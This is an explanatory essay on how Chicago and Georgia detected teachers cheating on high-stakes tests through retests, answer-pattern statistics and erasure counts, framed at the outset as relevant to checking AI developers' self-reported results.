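# Retesting classrooms to detect teacher cheating, and what it suggests for checking AI developers' reported results

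## What teacher cheating is and what a retest can show

Teacher cheating is the altering, supplying or leaking of test answers by school staff, including principals, counselors and test coordinators. The temptation is strongest on high-stakes tests, whose scores bring rewards or penalties to students, teachers or schools. In California, teachers at schools with large score increases could earn up to $25,000 extra, and some other states made whole staffs reapply for their jobs after years of bad results, according to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003). The people with money or jobs at risk usually also hand out the booklets and collect the answer sheets. AI developers are in a similar position when they test their own models and publish the scores.

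One way to check doubtful test scores is to retest the same students soon afterward under outside supervision. Chicago's school district did this in spring 2002 with the help of the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt. In *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002), they reported that scores dropped a lot in classrooms suspected of cheating, while the other classrooms kept almost all their gains.

### What hung on Chicago's test

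Each May, Chicago's students in grades three to eight took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a national multiple-choice exam with one reading section and three math sections. Until 1996, teachers and parents mainly used the scores to see how a child was doing. The district then attached consequences to the scores under Paul Vallas, who was its chief executive from 1995 to 2001, according to Education Next's *Retaining Retention*.

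The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its students reached the national norm in reading; mathematics did not count. If the school failed to improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob counts 71 elementary schools on probation in 1996–97. The district did not carry out the threat against any of them before 2000, but as early as 1997 their teachers and administrators reported being extremely worried about their jobs.

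Children with low scores could be made to repeat a year. The district ended "social promotion", the practice of moving students up a grade whatever their results, and set minimum reading and mathematics scores for third, sixth and eighth graders. *Ending Social Promotion* (Nagaoka and Roderick, 2004) gives the cutoffs in grade equivalents, a scale on which an average sixth grader in the eighth month of the school year scores 6.8. The cutoffs were 2.8 for third grade, 5.3 for sixth and, at first, 7.0 for eighth. Roughly a fifth of American third graders score below the third-grade cutoff, but about half of Chicago's did in spring 1997. Students who missed the cutoff went to summer school and took the test again in August, and most of those who failed a second time repeated the grade. That year the district held back 4,644 third graders (one in five of those the policy covered), 3,047 sixth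 graders and 2,217 eighth graders.

A few answers could determine whether a student moved up or repeated the grade, and a third-grade teacher who changed those answers could tell herself that she was sparing a child a wasted year. She may have been right, since Nagaoka and Roderick found no lasting academic benefit for the third graders whom the district held back, and some harm for the sixth graders. By spring 2002 the rule had softened, and students who scored somewhat below the cutoff could still move up based on grades, attendance and homework. But the test still affected probation and summer school, and it determined which seventh graders could apply to the most sought-after high schools.

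Cheating seems to have followed these incentives. In 2003 Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, estimated from the district's records that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms a year. Across all classrooms, they found no statistically detectable effect of the new rules. In classrooms with weak earlier results, however, the likelihood of cheating on a given subject test rose by 0.43 percentage points under one policy and 0.65 under the other, against a baseline of 1.1 percent. Classrooms with strong earlier results, which neither rule threatened much, showed no significant change. These figures are based on statistical flags rather than confessions, but it would be odd for an innocent pattern to increase just where the pressure did.

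### How adults cheat, and what falls short of it

The bluntest way for teachers to cheat is to change students' answer sheets after the test. This was easy in Chicago, where school staff were supposed to "clean" the sheets, erasing stray marks and darkening faint answers, before sending them off. Other teachers give students answers during the test. Still others get a copy of the exam in advance and drill the class on the actual questions. Chicago delivered its test booklets one or two weeks early, and school officials acknowledged that some teachers kept copies from year to year.

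These methods can occur together. At the Costano School in East Palo Alto, California, a celebrated high-poverty school, 11 former students told the *San Jose Mercury News* that teachers had given them improper help, and a former teacher said that an administrator had encouraged him to cheat. An examination of the answer sheets then showed an unusually large number of answers changed from wrong to right. Jacob and Levitt describe the case in "To Catch a Cheat," published in *Education Next*.

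Giving a class ten extra minutes is subtler because it leaves no odd marks on the paper, and Jacob and Levitt doubt that their statistical method would detect it. They also set aside a practice that appeared to be quite common in Chicago, in which teachers filled in questions that students had left blank. The test had four choices per question and no penalty for guessing, so a teacher who filled eight blanks at random would add two correct answers on average. Many people would call that unethical, but Jacob and Levitt regard it as different from replacing a child's wrong answer with the right one. A teacher could say she had told the class beforehand to mark "C" for anything unfinished, which is ordinary test-taking advice.

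Teachers who teach to the test concentrate on the skills and question types that the exam favors, but the students still answer the questions themselves. Jacob's item-by-item analysis of Chicago's results suggests that this happened after 1996. Students improved by 7.1 percentage points on questions about number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but only 4.3 on problem-solving. Students who get better at computation have learned some mathematics, though their total scores may overstate how much they know. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) classify kinds of test preparation by their likely effect on the validity of score gains.

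Phelps disputes the claim that high stakes inflate scores in this way and calls it a fallacy. He cites a scandal of the 1980s, when a physician named John Cannell noticed that every state using national tests claimed to be above the national average. Cannell blamed cheating and lax security, and the tests he had looked at carried no stakes. A retest can only partly separate the two explanations. Students who have been drilled in computation will do well on any form of the same exam, so they will keep their gains on a retest. To find out how narrow those gains are, a district would need a different kind of exam, but different exams measure somewhat different things.

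### One invented class

Suppose Room 12 is a fifth-grade class of five students. Chicago's results are in standard score points, and a typical student gains about 15 points a year. Last spring the five students scored 190, 196, 200, 204 and 210. This spring they scored 212, 226, 228, 238 and 236. Their gains are 22, 30, 28, 34 and 26, and the class's score gain is the average of these, 28.

The standard deviation measures how far a set of numbers spreads around its average. Room 12's gains differ from their average of 28 by −6, 2, 0, 6 and −2. The squares of these differences average 16, so the standard deviation is the square root of that, 4 points. The same calculation works for whole classes. Suppose the city has 1,000 fifth-grade classes whose gains average 15 points with a standard deviation of 6.5. Room 12 is then two standard deviations above the average. If the gains follow the usual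 bell curve, about 977 classes had smaller gains. This puts Room 12 at roughly the 98th percentile, where the percentile is the percentage of classes with smaller gains.

Honest classes land there too, and some luck usually helps them. The questions may have suited them, or the guesses may have fallen well. On another day that luck will not repeat itself, and the result will probably be more ordinary. This is regression to the mean, and it has a size that one can work out. If luck on the day of this spring's test accounts for a share λ of the variance in gains between classes (variance is the square of the standard deviation), a class should expect on a second test to lose about

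λ × (its own gain − the average gain).

With λ at one fifth, an honest Room 12 should lose 0.2 × 13, or 2.6 points, without anybody having touched an answer sheet.

An honest class that a method marks as suspect is a false positive. How many of the marked classes are false positives depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all classes in which cheating really occurred. Take a base rate of 4 percent, so that 40 of the 1,000 classes cheated, and a method that catches half of them while wrongly marking 2 percent of the honest ones. (Jacob and Levitt got the 2 percent figure when they simulated an outstanding teacher, so it is probably too high for an ordinary one.) The method marks 20 cheating classes and about 19 honest ones. In general, with base rate b, detection rate s and false-positive rate f, the share of marked classes that really cheated is

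bs / (bs + (1 − b)f),

which here comes to 51 percent. If only 1 class in 100 cheated, the same method would be right about one time in five. A 2 percent error rate sounds small, and it is small for any single honest teacher, but there are so many honest teachers that their errors pile up. This is the main reason for following a statistical flag with some further test.

### Why knowledge should survive a second test

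The district could retest Room 12 with a parallel form, a different set of questions built to measure the same skill at the same difficulty. If the students learned what their scores imply, they still know it a few weeks later and may have gained a point or two. If somebody else supplied the answers, their scores should return to about what they can do alone. Having drilled answers to leaked questions doesn't help students when the questions are different, and having been given extra time on the first test doesn't help them when an outsider times the retest.

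The following spring's test would also show some of this, since false gains do not last. But by then the students are spread across other classrooms, and their new teachers may cheat for them. A prompt retest avoids both problems. Chicago held its retest three to four weeks after the first test. Specially trained staff from the central office gave a different version of the exam and guarded the answer sheets closely.

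That safeguard depends on keeping the second form secret. Between 1993 and 2000 the district had only three forms of the Iowa test and reused them for retests, summer school and midyear testing, so teachers had probably seen the same questions several times. Jacob and Levitt found no significant rise in suspected cheating when a form was reused. This suggests that teaching old questions was not a large part of what they detected, although a class taught those questions thoroughly could in principle do well on the retest too.

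Even if the second form of the test is sound, a drop in scores can have causes other than cheating. Suppose Room 12's average falls 16 points, from 228 to 212. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If a student's score typically varies by 8 points between two sittings, the average of a class of 25 typically varies by only 8/√25, or 1.6 points. This assumes that the students' scores vary independently, which would not be true if a fire drill or a heat wave affected the whole class.

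Lower effort is harder to dismiss as an explanation for a drop in scores on the retest. Chicago's staff specifically told students that the retest would not affect them, which gave children a reason not to try. There is some evidence that students try harder on these tests when the stakes are higher. The share of eighth graders who answered every mathematics question rose from 58 percent in 1994 to nearly 63 percent in 1998, after the promotion rule came in. The second form might also be harder than the first. Chicago's students took a separate state exam in the same years, and Jacob found that its reading passages were longer and that some of its questions had several correct answers. A class could do worse on a test like that without any cheating.

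The remedy for all of these is to retest control classrooms, which nobody suspects, with the same form, the same staff and the same announcement that the result does not count. Some of them should have gains as large as those of the suspected classes, so that regression to the mean should lower their scores about as much. If such classes fall by 4 points while Room 12 falls by 16, then lower effort, regression to the mean and a harder form together account for about 4 points, leaving 12 to be explained. An earlier Chicago study used a version of this comparison. According to Jacob and Levitt, a researcher named Perlman picked out 23 suspect schools in the mid-1980s, using tips and signs such as heavy erasures and unnecessarily large orders of blank answer sheets. When those schools and 17 comparison schools took a second form under tighter control, the suspect schools did much worse.

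The subtraction works only if the innocent causes affect both groups about equally. Students in a suspected class might care less than control students about a test that does not count, in which case part of the 12 points would reflect lower effort. A control class may also have cheated undetected, and its own drop would then make Room 12 look better than it should.

The drop in scores on the retest also doesn't show who cheated. In every grade except the third, Chicago's teachers generally swapped classes to give the exam. Room 12's scores could have been inflated by its own teacher, the colleague who supervised the test, or the coordinator who kept the booklets and answer sheets until they left the building.

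## Flagging classrooms by score gains and answer patterns

A district cannot retest every class, so it needs a way to pick out the suspicious ones. Room 12's 28-point gain, at the 98th percentile, is a poor reason on its own to retest it, because honest classes can gain that much too. Besides the gain, Jacob and Levitt considered how the same students scored a year later and whether the class's answers looked like the students' own work.

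The district's files gave them every answer that each student marked on the Iowa test from 1993 to 2000, along with earlier and later scores and details such as age, race and eligibility for free lunch. The data covered grades three to seven, with about 1,000 classes per grade each year and more than 700,000 yearly student records in all. They left out eighth graders, who did not take the Iowa test the following spring, and classes with fewer than ten usable students. (Room 12 has only five, to keep the arithmetic short.) They did not have the paper answer sheets, so they could not look for erasures.

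### Gains that vanish

A teacher who changes answers raises this year's scores without teaching anything. Next year's gain then starts from a false height, and the students seem to learn very little or even to go backward. Jacob and Levitt rank each class's average gain against all other classes in the same grade, subject and year, on a scale from 0 to 1. They rank the gain that the same students make over the following year too, whichever classrooms those students have moved to. They then calculate

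SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

Room 12 ranks at 0.98 this year. If its students rank at 0.05 next year, SCORE is 0.96 + 0.90 = 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. If they instead had an excellent teacher this year and rank slightly below average next year, at 0.45, SCORE is 0.96 + 0.30 = 1.26. Squaring gives extra weight to extremes. A class with terms of 1 and 0.5 before squaring gets 1.25, while a class with 0.75 for both gets 1.13, although both pairs add up to 1.5.

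They count a class as high on SCORE if it is above a set percentile of all classes, and they try the 80th, 90th and 95th as cutoffs. If a class's ranks in the two years were unrelated, the 95th percentile would be about 1.44. The real 95th percentile is probably higher, because regression to the mean makes it fairly common for a small gain to follow a big one. An honest class that had a lucky test day this spring can therefore get a high SCORE, so they also looked at the answers.

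### What each student would probably have answered

To recognize a strange set of answers, one needs some idea of the ordinary set. Jacob and Levitt estimate this with a multinomial logit, a standard statistical model for choices among several options. For each question, the probability that a student picks option j is

P(j) = exp(βⱼ·X) / [exp(β_A·X) + exp(β_B·X) + exp(β_C·X) + exp(β_D·X)].

X contains the student's background characteristics and their reading and mathematics scores from other years. Each β is a set of weights for one option, fitted to the answers of the other students who took the same test. Suppose a student's weighted sum βⱼ·X is 1 for option C and 0 for each of the other three. Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, the student's chance of choosing C is 2.72/5.72, or 48 percent, and the chance of choosing each other option is 17 percent.

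The model predicts which option a student will choose, not just whether the answer will be right, so a wrong answer shared by half the class can also count as evidence. The model's inputs, X, also include the student's scores from the following year. A child who really learned fractions should still do well next spring, which raises her predicted chance of getting a hard fractions question right this spring. Her correct answer is then less surprising and less likely to cast suspicion on her teacher.

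### Four signs in the answers

The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of answers on many sheets. To find such runs, Jacob and Levitt take every string of three to seven consecutive questions and multiply the predicted probabilities of a student's answers. They then multiply these products across all the students in the class who gave the identical string, and keep the smallest result for the class. If four students in Room 12 give the same three answers to hard questions, and each answer had a probability of one quarter, the probability is 1/64 for one student's string and about 1 in 17 million for all four. If four strong students each have a 90 percent chance of getting each of three easy questions right, the probability that they all get all three right is 28 percent.

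The 1 in 17 million isn't the chance that Room 12 is innocent. The multiplication assumes that students answer independently, but children who share a teacher don't. The two economists admit this and use the number only to rank classes. The ranking is sound as long as honest classmates' answers are about equally similar in every class, but a teacher who drills everyone in one unusual method could make a class look odd.

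Cheating that avoids long runs may still make a class's answers too alike across the whole test. To measure this, they compare actual choices with predicted ones. A student who chose C when the model gave C a probability of 0.25 gets a residual of 0.75 for C and −0.25 for each other option. They add the residuals for each option over the n students in the class and calculate

v = (R_A² + R_B² + R_C² + R_D²) / n,

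where R_A is the class total for option A, and so on. If Room 12's five students are all guessing and all choose C, the totals are 3.75, −1.25, −1.25 and −1.25, and v is 3.75. If two choose C and the others choose one option each, v is only 0.15. If the question is easy, with a 90 percent chance for C, v is about 0.07 when everyone chooses C. The class average of v over all questions is the measure of overall similarity.

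A teacher may change answers to only some questions, so they also calculate the variance of v across questions. Suppose that on a 40-question test, a class has a v of 3.75 on eight questions and 0.15 on the rest. The average is 0.87 and the variance is about 2.1. A class whose students always answer somewhat alike, perhaps because of how their teacher covers the material, might have a v of 0.87 on every question, which gives the same average but no variance.

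Their last measure, which doesn't use a logit, checks whether a class tends to get hard questions right and easy ones wrong, the opposite of the usual pattern among students with the same total score. Suppose a test has one easy and one hard question, and 90 percent of the students who got exactly one right got the easy one. A student who did the same deviates from the group's average answers by (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)², or 0.02. A student who got only the hard one right deviates by 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62. The measure subtracts the average deviation for students with the same total score, 0.18 here, from each student's deviation and adds up the results over the class.

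### Adding up the ranks

These measures have different units, so Jacob and Levitt again convert them to ranks between 0 and 1 within each grade, subject and year. The combined statistic is

ANSWERS = (rank on identical block)² + (rank on overall similarity)² + (rank on uneven similarity)² + (rank on hard-right, easy-wrong)².

In the working-paper version, Jacob and Levitt print the complete answers of two real Chicago classes that took the same test, with their percentile ranks. They suspect one class of cheating and consider the other typical.

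| Measure | Suspected class | Typical class |
|---|---|---|
| Least likely identical block | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Overall similarity | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Uneven similarity across questions | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Hard questions right, easy ones wrong | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| ANSWERS (sum of the squares) | 3.92 | 0.56 |

In the suspected class, 15 of the 23 students gave the same nine answers to questions 28 through 36 of a 44-question test. Three of those answers were wrong, so whoever supplied them was probably not working from an answer key. Six of the 15 students left the last seven or eight questions blank, which makes it harder to believe that they suddenly agreed on their own just before that point. The class's average score rose by 1.7 grade equivalents that year, against 0.9 for all comparable classes, and fell by 0.3 the next. The students who did not share the nine answers had ordinary gains.

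Even so, researchers cannot tell from the file which method of cheating produced the answers, though Jacob and Levitt note that erasure patterns might have helped.

Jacob and Levitt were guessing when they gave the four measures equal weight. The 2002 retest let them check, and they found that the best predictor of a drop in scores was students answering hard questions correctly while missing easy ones. They had chosen the classes for that retest without SCORE's second term because it needed the next year's scores, which did not exist yet.

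### From strange classes to a count of cheating

Some honest classes will be extreme on both SCORE and ANSWERS by bad luck. To estimate how many classes cheated, Jacob and Levitt subtract the number they would expect by chance:

cheating classes = N_both − N × S × A.

N is the number of classes, and N_both is the number above the cutoffs on both statistics. S is the share of honest classes above the SCORE cutoff, and A is the share of honest classes above the ANSWERS cutoff. Nobody knows which classes are honest, so the researchers estimate S and A from the middle of the data, where they expect few cheaters. Among classes between the 50th and 75th percentiles on ANSWERS, 3.8 percent were above the 95th percentile on SCORE. Among classes in the same band on SCORE, 2.6 percent were above the 95th percentile on ANSWERS. About one class in 1,000 should therefore be above both cutoffs by chance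 (1,000 × 0.038 × 0.026). For a single subject test, they estimate 11 cheating classes in 1,000, which implies that about 12 were above both.

A flagged teacher is much less likely to be guilty under a looser cutoff. At the 80th percentile on both statistics, the same calculation gives about 26 classes per 1,000 flagged by chance and 21 that cheated. Fewer than half of the flagged classes would then be guilty, compared with roughly nine in ten at the 95th. The looser cutoff is still useful for estimating how much cheating there is, because we can subtract the number of classes expected by chance without identifying which ones are honest.

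The subtraction depends on three assumptions:

- Cheating makes both large score swings and strange answers more likely.
- If the cheating classes had not cheated, they would have had the same mix of SCORE and ANSWERS values as the honest ones.
- In honest classes, the correlation between SCORE and ANSWERS is the same at the top of the range as in the middle.

The claim that cheating raises both statistics is hard to dispute. The claim that cheaters would otherwise resemble everyone else is less secure, because the flagged classes tended to have weaker earlier results, and weak classes might have more erratic scores anyway. Jacob and Levitt adjusted gains for past scores and background and got similar results. The most important assumption is that, without cheating, the correlation between the two statistics would be constant across the range. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody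 can observe the top of the range without cheating. If unusual but honest teaching produces both odd answers and short-lived gains, some of the excess attributed to cheating is innocent.

The evidence on this point is fairly good, though indirect. When classes are sorted by ANSWERS, the share with a very high SCORE rises only slightly over the first three quarters of the range, then rises steeply at the far end. An ordinary correlation would be unlikely to bend so sharply. The same calculation on imaginary classes of randomly shuffled students found no cheating (the estimate was slightly below zero). This rules out a purely mechanical error but not an unusual style of teaching, because shuffled students have no teacher in common.

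If answers were similar because a teacher had spent months on fractions, the questions with the most similar answers should mostly be about fractions. On the mathematics section checked, the three most suspicious questions in a typical class covered an average of 2.4 different skills, and the figure was about the same in flagged classes. Reading is harder to check, because cheating on a passage and happening to have taught its topic would both affect answers to the questions on that passage.

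The working paper also compares classes whose gains were in the top tenth, selected without using the following year's scores. A year later, students had kept 81 percent of their excess gain in classes whose answer patterns were in the less suspicious half, but only 13 percent in classes whose patterns were in the most suspicious 1 percent. A good teacher with an unusual method might produce strange answer patterns, but it is less clear why that teacher's students would lose nearly all of what they had learned within a year.

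Student copying is another possible explanation. A child who copies one year would probably copy the next, but Jacob and Levitt found almost no correlation (about 0.01) between being in a suspicious block one year and being in one the next.

For any one subject test, the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.1 percent of classes. For cheating on at least one of the four tests, Jacob and Levitt estimate 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classes a year:

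| Cutoff on SCORE | ANSWERS above 80th percentile | ANSWERS above 90th | ANSWERS above 95th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 4.5% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| 90th percentile | 5.6% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 95th percentile | 5.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |

These correspond to roughly 200 classrooms a year. The yearly figure is less than four times the single-test figure because the same classes were often flagged on more than one test. A class flagged on exactly one other subject was about ten percentage points more likely to be flagged on a given test, and a class flagged on all three others was 63 points more likely, against a baseline of 1.1 percent. One would expect this if an adult had a week alone with the answer sheets. But an honest class with some lasting peculiarity might also be flagged repeatedly, so this evidence is weaker than the rate at which the gains vanished.

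### Cheating on purpose to test the method

No one had a list of Chicago's real cheaters to check the flags against, so Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating. They took the fifth-grade results from 1993, before the high-stakes rules, and altered the answers of one class at a time. In one version they changed a block of consecutive answers to the correct ones. In another, meant to imitate a more careful cheater, they corrected every other wrong answer. They also imitated a strong teacher, whose students improve on the easiest questions they had been missing and keep 80 percent of the gain the next year. They counted how often the altered class was above the 95th percentile on both statistics.

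| Answers changed per student | Share of class | Block of answers | Scattered answers | Strong teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | one quarter | 4.0% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 3 | half | 20.1% | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| 6 | half | 54.0% | 33.8% | 2.6% |
| 6 | all | 87.3% | 86.1% | 17.0% |
| 9 | all | 89.5% | 91.4% | 37.5% |

The method nearly always misses a teacher who corrects three answers for a quarter of the class. When a teacher corrects a block of six answers for half the class, which raises the class average by more than half a grade equivalent, the method catches it only 54 percent of the time. Scores vary so much from year to year that a boost of this size often lifts a class from a poor gain to an ordinary one, which doesn't look suspicious. A teacher whose students learned little that year therefore has both a strong motive to cheat and a good chance of going unnoticed.

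This is the main reason Jacob and Levitt regard 4 to 5 percent as a minimum. False positives raise the estimate, but in the simulations they are rare at ordinary levels of good teaching. A strong teacher who produces the six-answer gain for half the class is falsely flagged 2.6 percent of the time (2 percent in the published article), compared with 1.1 percent for the unaltered classes.

The risk of a false flag grows with the teacher's success, reaching 37.5 percent when the whole class averages nine additional correct answers per student. Such a class would gain well over two grade equivalents on average, which about one class in 1,000 did, cheaters included. The highest false-flag rates would therefore affect very few teachers, but those few would include the best in the city. If a district planned to use the results for discipline, Jacob and Levitt suggest requiring that most or all of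 the gain disappear the next year. This would miss more cheaters but protect more of the exceptional teachers.

The low error rates also depend on how the simulation defines a strong teacher. A teacher who concentrated on the hardest material, or whose students forgot half of it over the summer, would look more like a cheater than the strong teacher in the table.

### Who cheated, and under what pressure

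The flags rose in weak classrooms after 1996, but it is less clear how much school probation and the end of social promotion, the two new policies, each contributed. In the text of their 2003 article, Jacob and Levitt attribute 0.43 percentage points to probation and 0.65 to the end of social promotion, but their regression coefficients give the reverse. For a class one standard deviation (0.66 grade equivalents) below average, probation adds 0.19 + 0.70 × 0.66, or 0.65 points, and the end of social promotion adds 0.11 + 0.49 × 0.66, or 0.43.

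The corrected order makes more sense, since probation threatened the adults' jobs while the promotion rule threatened only the children's progress. Both estimates are imprecise enough that the gap between them may be due to chance. In the 2003 regression, both policies have a statistically significant effect that is larger in classes with lower earlier scores, although the Chicago Reporter described the research as finding an effect from probation and none from holding students back.

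Students who drill the same material in the same way may also give more uniform answers without cheating, and low-scoring schools changed their teaching after 1996. But the drilling would have to produce gains that disappear the next year, and the check on mathematics skills provides no evidence that one topic caused the uniformity.

Third-grade teachers, who gave the test to their own students, were about 50 percent more likely to have a flagged class. In reading, the estimated cheating rate was 2.4 percent in third grade and 0.6 percent in seventh. Classes that mixed two grades were 65 percent less likely to be flagged, which Jacob and Levitt attribute to the trouble of handling two tests with different answers. The method may also account for part of the difference, because it works less well when fewer students take each test, as in a mixed class.

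A class was about 20 percent more likely to be flagged for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of its students whose scores counted in the official results. Within flagged classes, teachers were less likely to have changed answers for students whose scores did not count. They were about six percentage points more likely to have changed answers for students between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally than for those in the top quarter. A school's probation status depended on how many of its students reached the national norm in reading, so raising the scores of students just below the norm helped most.

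Classes in poorer schools and in predominantly Black schools were also more likely to be flagged. This may reflect greater pressure on those schools, which were more often at risk of probation. The model may also predict answers less well there, in which case some of the difference would come from false positives. The regressions cannot separate these explanations. If a district acted on the flags alone, any false positives would fall disproportionately on these schools.

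The additional cheating was too small to account for Chicago's rising scores. Jacob and Levitt calculate that if the new rules increased cheating by half a percentage point, and each cheating teacher raised a class's scores by two grade equivalents, the city's average reading score would rise by only 0.01 of a grade equivalent.

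## Flagging classrooms by wrong-to-right erasures

Jacob and Levitt had only the students' final answers, so they could not tell a child who first marked C from one whose B was changed to a C after the test. The paper answer sheet usually shows the erasure.

### What a scanner picks up

An eraser leaves some of a pencil mark's graphite behind, and infrared scanners detect that graphite but not the printed form. In Georgia, the scanning software gives every bubble a darkness value from 0 to 15, according to the *Erasure Analysis Process Overview* (2016) from the Governor's Office of Student Achievement, a state agency that audits school data. A value of 5 or more can count as an answer, 3 or 4 is too light to be one, and anything lower is probably blank paper. Once the software has identified the student's answer to a question, it reports any lighter bubble at 3 or above as a possible erasure.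 The answer key then shows whether the change was wrong-to-right, right-to-wrong or wrong-to-wrong.

Audrey Qualls, a measurement researcher at the University of Iowa, found that machine scans undercounted erasures, so she and her assistants counted them by hand (Viadero 2001, *In Short*). An undercount does little harm if it is the same for every class, but scans may miss more erasures where teachers changed answers, since an adult working carefully after school might erase more thoroughly than a child in a hurry.

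False detections seem to be rarer. Georgia's testing contractor, CTB/McGraw-Hill, had people examine 19,487 students' papers from 17 schools, and they confirmed over 96 percent of the wrong-to-right changes that the scanner had reported. The rest were probably unintended marks. When a child's answer is right, a smudge in any other bubble on that line looks like a wrong-to-right erasure, because all the other bubbles are wrong. So does a stray mark there that school staff erase when they "clean" the sheets, as Chicago's staff were supposed to do.

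### Georgia's three-standard-deviation rule

In spring 2009, Georgia's students in grades one to eight took the Criterion-Referenced Competency Test, which helped determine whether schools met their federal targets. CTB scanned the answer sheets in reading, language arts and mathematics, about 125,000 per grade and subject. For each class it calculated m, the average number of wrong-to-right erasures per student. The Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Statewide Analysis* (2010) gives the rule for flagging a class:

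m > μ + 3σ/√n.

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for all students in the state in that grade and subject, and n is the number of students tested in the class. Dividing by √n raises the threshold for small classes, because their averages vary more. In fifth-grade mathematics μ was 1.82 and σ was 2.54, so a class of 20 needed an average above 3.52 to be flagged, and a class of five needed one above 5.23.

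Suppose the five students in Room 12 have 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 wrong-to-right erasures, an average of 6. The standard deviation for the average of a class this size is 2.54/√5, or 1.14, so Room 12 is 3.7 standard deviations above the state's average, and the rule flags it. Now suppose instead that four of the students have one wrong-to-right erasure each, while the fifth marked her answers one line too low, noticed, and moved them. She changed 30 answers, 23 of them from wrong to right. The class average is then 27/5, or 5.4, and the rule still flags Room 12.

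CTB then calculated the percentage of each school's classes that it had flagged, and the state sorted schools into four bands. The Governor's Office of Student Achievement's *Office of Student Achievement's Comprehensive 2014 CRCT Analysis* (2015) gives the 2009 counts:

| Band of concern | Share of classes flagged | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0–5% | 1,488 |
| Minimal | 6–10% | 192 |
| Moderate | 11–24% | 103 |
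| Severe | 25% or more | 74 |

The bands are meant to keep one unusual class from putting a whole school under suspicion, but their effect depends on school size. A single flag puts a school with 16 class results in the minimal band, while a large school with one flagrant cheater could stay clear. Georgia later addressed the second problem by reviewing any school with a class at least seven standard deviations above average.

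The rule can also produce misleading flags when a class is very large. In 2013 the only school in the severe band was Woodstation Elementary, which had submitted all its sheets under the testing coordinator's name, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. State officials acknowledged that this might explain the flag. If a school submits 400 students as one class, the 2009 threshold for fifth-grade mathematics falls to 2.20, and a school with only slightly more wrong-to-right erasures than average will exceed it.

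### How often honest classes pass the threshold

The state said that the chance of wrongly flagging a classroom was less than one in 1,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. This is a little too low even on the state's own assumptions, because if class averages follow a normal curve, 1.35 in 1,000 are more than three standard deviations above the mean. The analysis covered 152,986 "classrooms", which works out at about 20 students each, so each must be one class's result in one subject. About 207 of these results should be flagged by chance, but about 4 percent were flagged, or roughly 6,100.

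The normal curve is a poor model here because the counts are skewed. In fifth-grade mathematics, the median student had one wrong-to-right erasure, the 95th percentile was six, and the highest count was 45. A negative binomial distribution is a standard model for skewed counts. Fitted to the state's average and standard deviation, and assuming 20 independent students per class, it puts about 6 in 1,000 honest classes above the threshold. If the same rate applied to every test, there would be around 900 flags instead of 207.

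Students in a class aren't independent either. Their teacher may have told all of them to go back and check their work, or to mark a guess and return to it. If ρ is the correlation between two classmates' erasure counts, the standard deviation of the class average grows by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 20 students and ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.4, so a class that the rule places three standard deviations above the mean is really only 2.1 above it. Even on a normal curve, about 16 in 1,000 honest classes would be that far above the mean. With ρ of 0.10, the figure would be 39 in 1,000, almost the same share that Georgia flagged. CTB's rule does not account for ρ, so a fairly mild resemblance among classmates could in principle have produced as many flags as the state had.

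Results from later years suggest that the background rate was lower than that. From 2010 to 2014 the same rule flagged between 1.1 and 2 percent of classes. By then everyone knew that the state was counting erasures, and officials had sent monitors to suspect schools and recommended rotating teachers during the tests. If nearly all of those later classes were honest, the rule flagged honest classes about ten times as often as the normal curve predicts, and similar rates in 2009 would account for between a quarter and a half of that year's flags. That estimate is probably too high, because tampering raised the state's average and standard deviation in 2009, which made honest classes less likely to be flagged.

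A single class slightly above the threshold is therefore weak evidence of cheating. For the 2015 tests, the Governor's Office of Student Achievement raised the cutoff for grades three to eight to four standard deviations, because classes between three and four "generally were not of concern" once it had looked at other indicators. The higher cutoff also lets a teacher correct more answers without the class being flagged. In a fifth-grade mathematics class of 20 with otherwise average erasing, a teacher could correct about 34 answers and stay under three standard deviations, or about 45 and stay under four.

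Innocent explanations are much weaker when many of a school's classes pass the threshold. The average Georgia school had about 82 class results in 2009, so at a background rate of 2 percent it would have one or two flags. A school of that size needed about 21 flags to reach the severe band. The 82 results are not independent, because the same children took all three subjects and a principal may urge everyone to recheck. But for this to explain the severe schools, whole schools must have erased very differently from their neighbors for innocent reasons, and most of those schools must have been in one district, since Atlanta had 44 of the 74 severe schools.

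*Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, by the governor's special investigators Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, reports that their experts considered cheating "the only plausible explanation" for the abnormally high figures. The investigators later obtained confessions. The experts' claim is reasonable for a school where most classes are far above the threshold, but it would be wrong about Room 12's misaligned sheet. CTB warned that other explanations were possible and that a flag should prompt a search for more evidence.

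### Ordinary reasons for erasing

Qualls studied normal erasing on Iowa Tests of Basic Skills papers from 16 Iowa districts where schools were under little pressure over scores, and compared them with papers from another state with slightly more pressure. In both states, most students changed between zero and six answers. When a student made only one change, it was from wrong to right just half the time, and with several changes the share was much lower. Qualls recommended using erasures as a "second step", after unusual gains, a tip or a machine scan had raised suspicion.

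Her percentages do not hold for every test. On Georgia's 2009 fifth-grade mathematics test, 62 percent of the erasures the scanner found were wrong-to-right. Tampering may have raised this figure, as may differences between scanner and hand counts. When better students change an answer, the new one is also more often correct.

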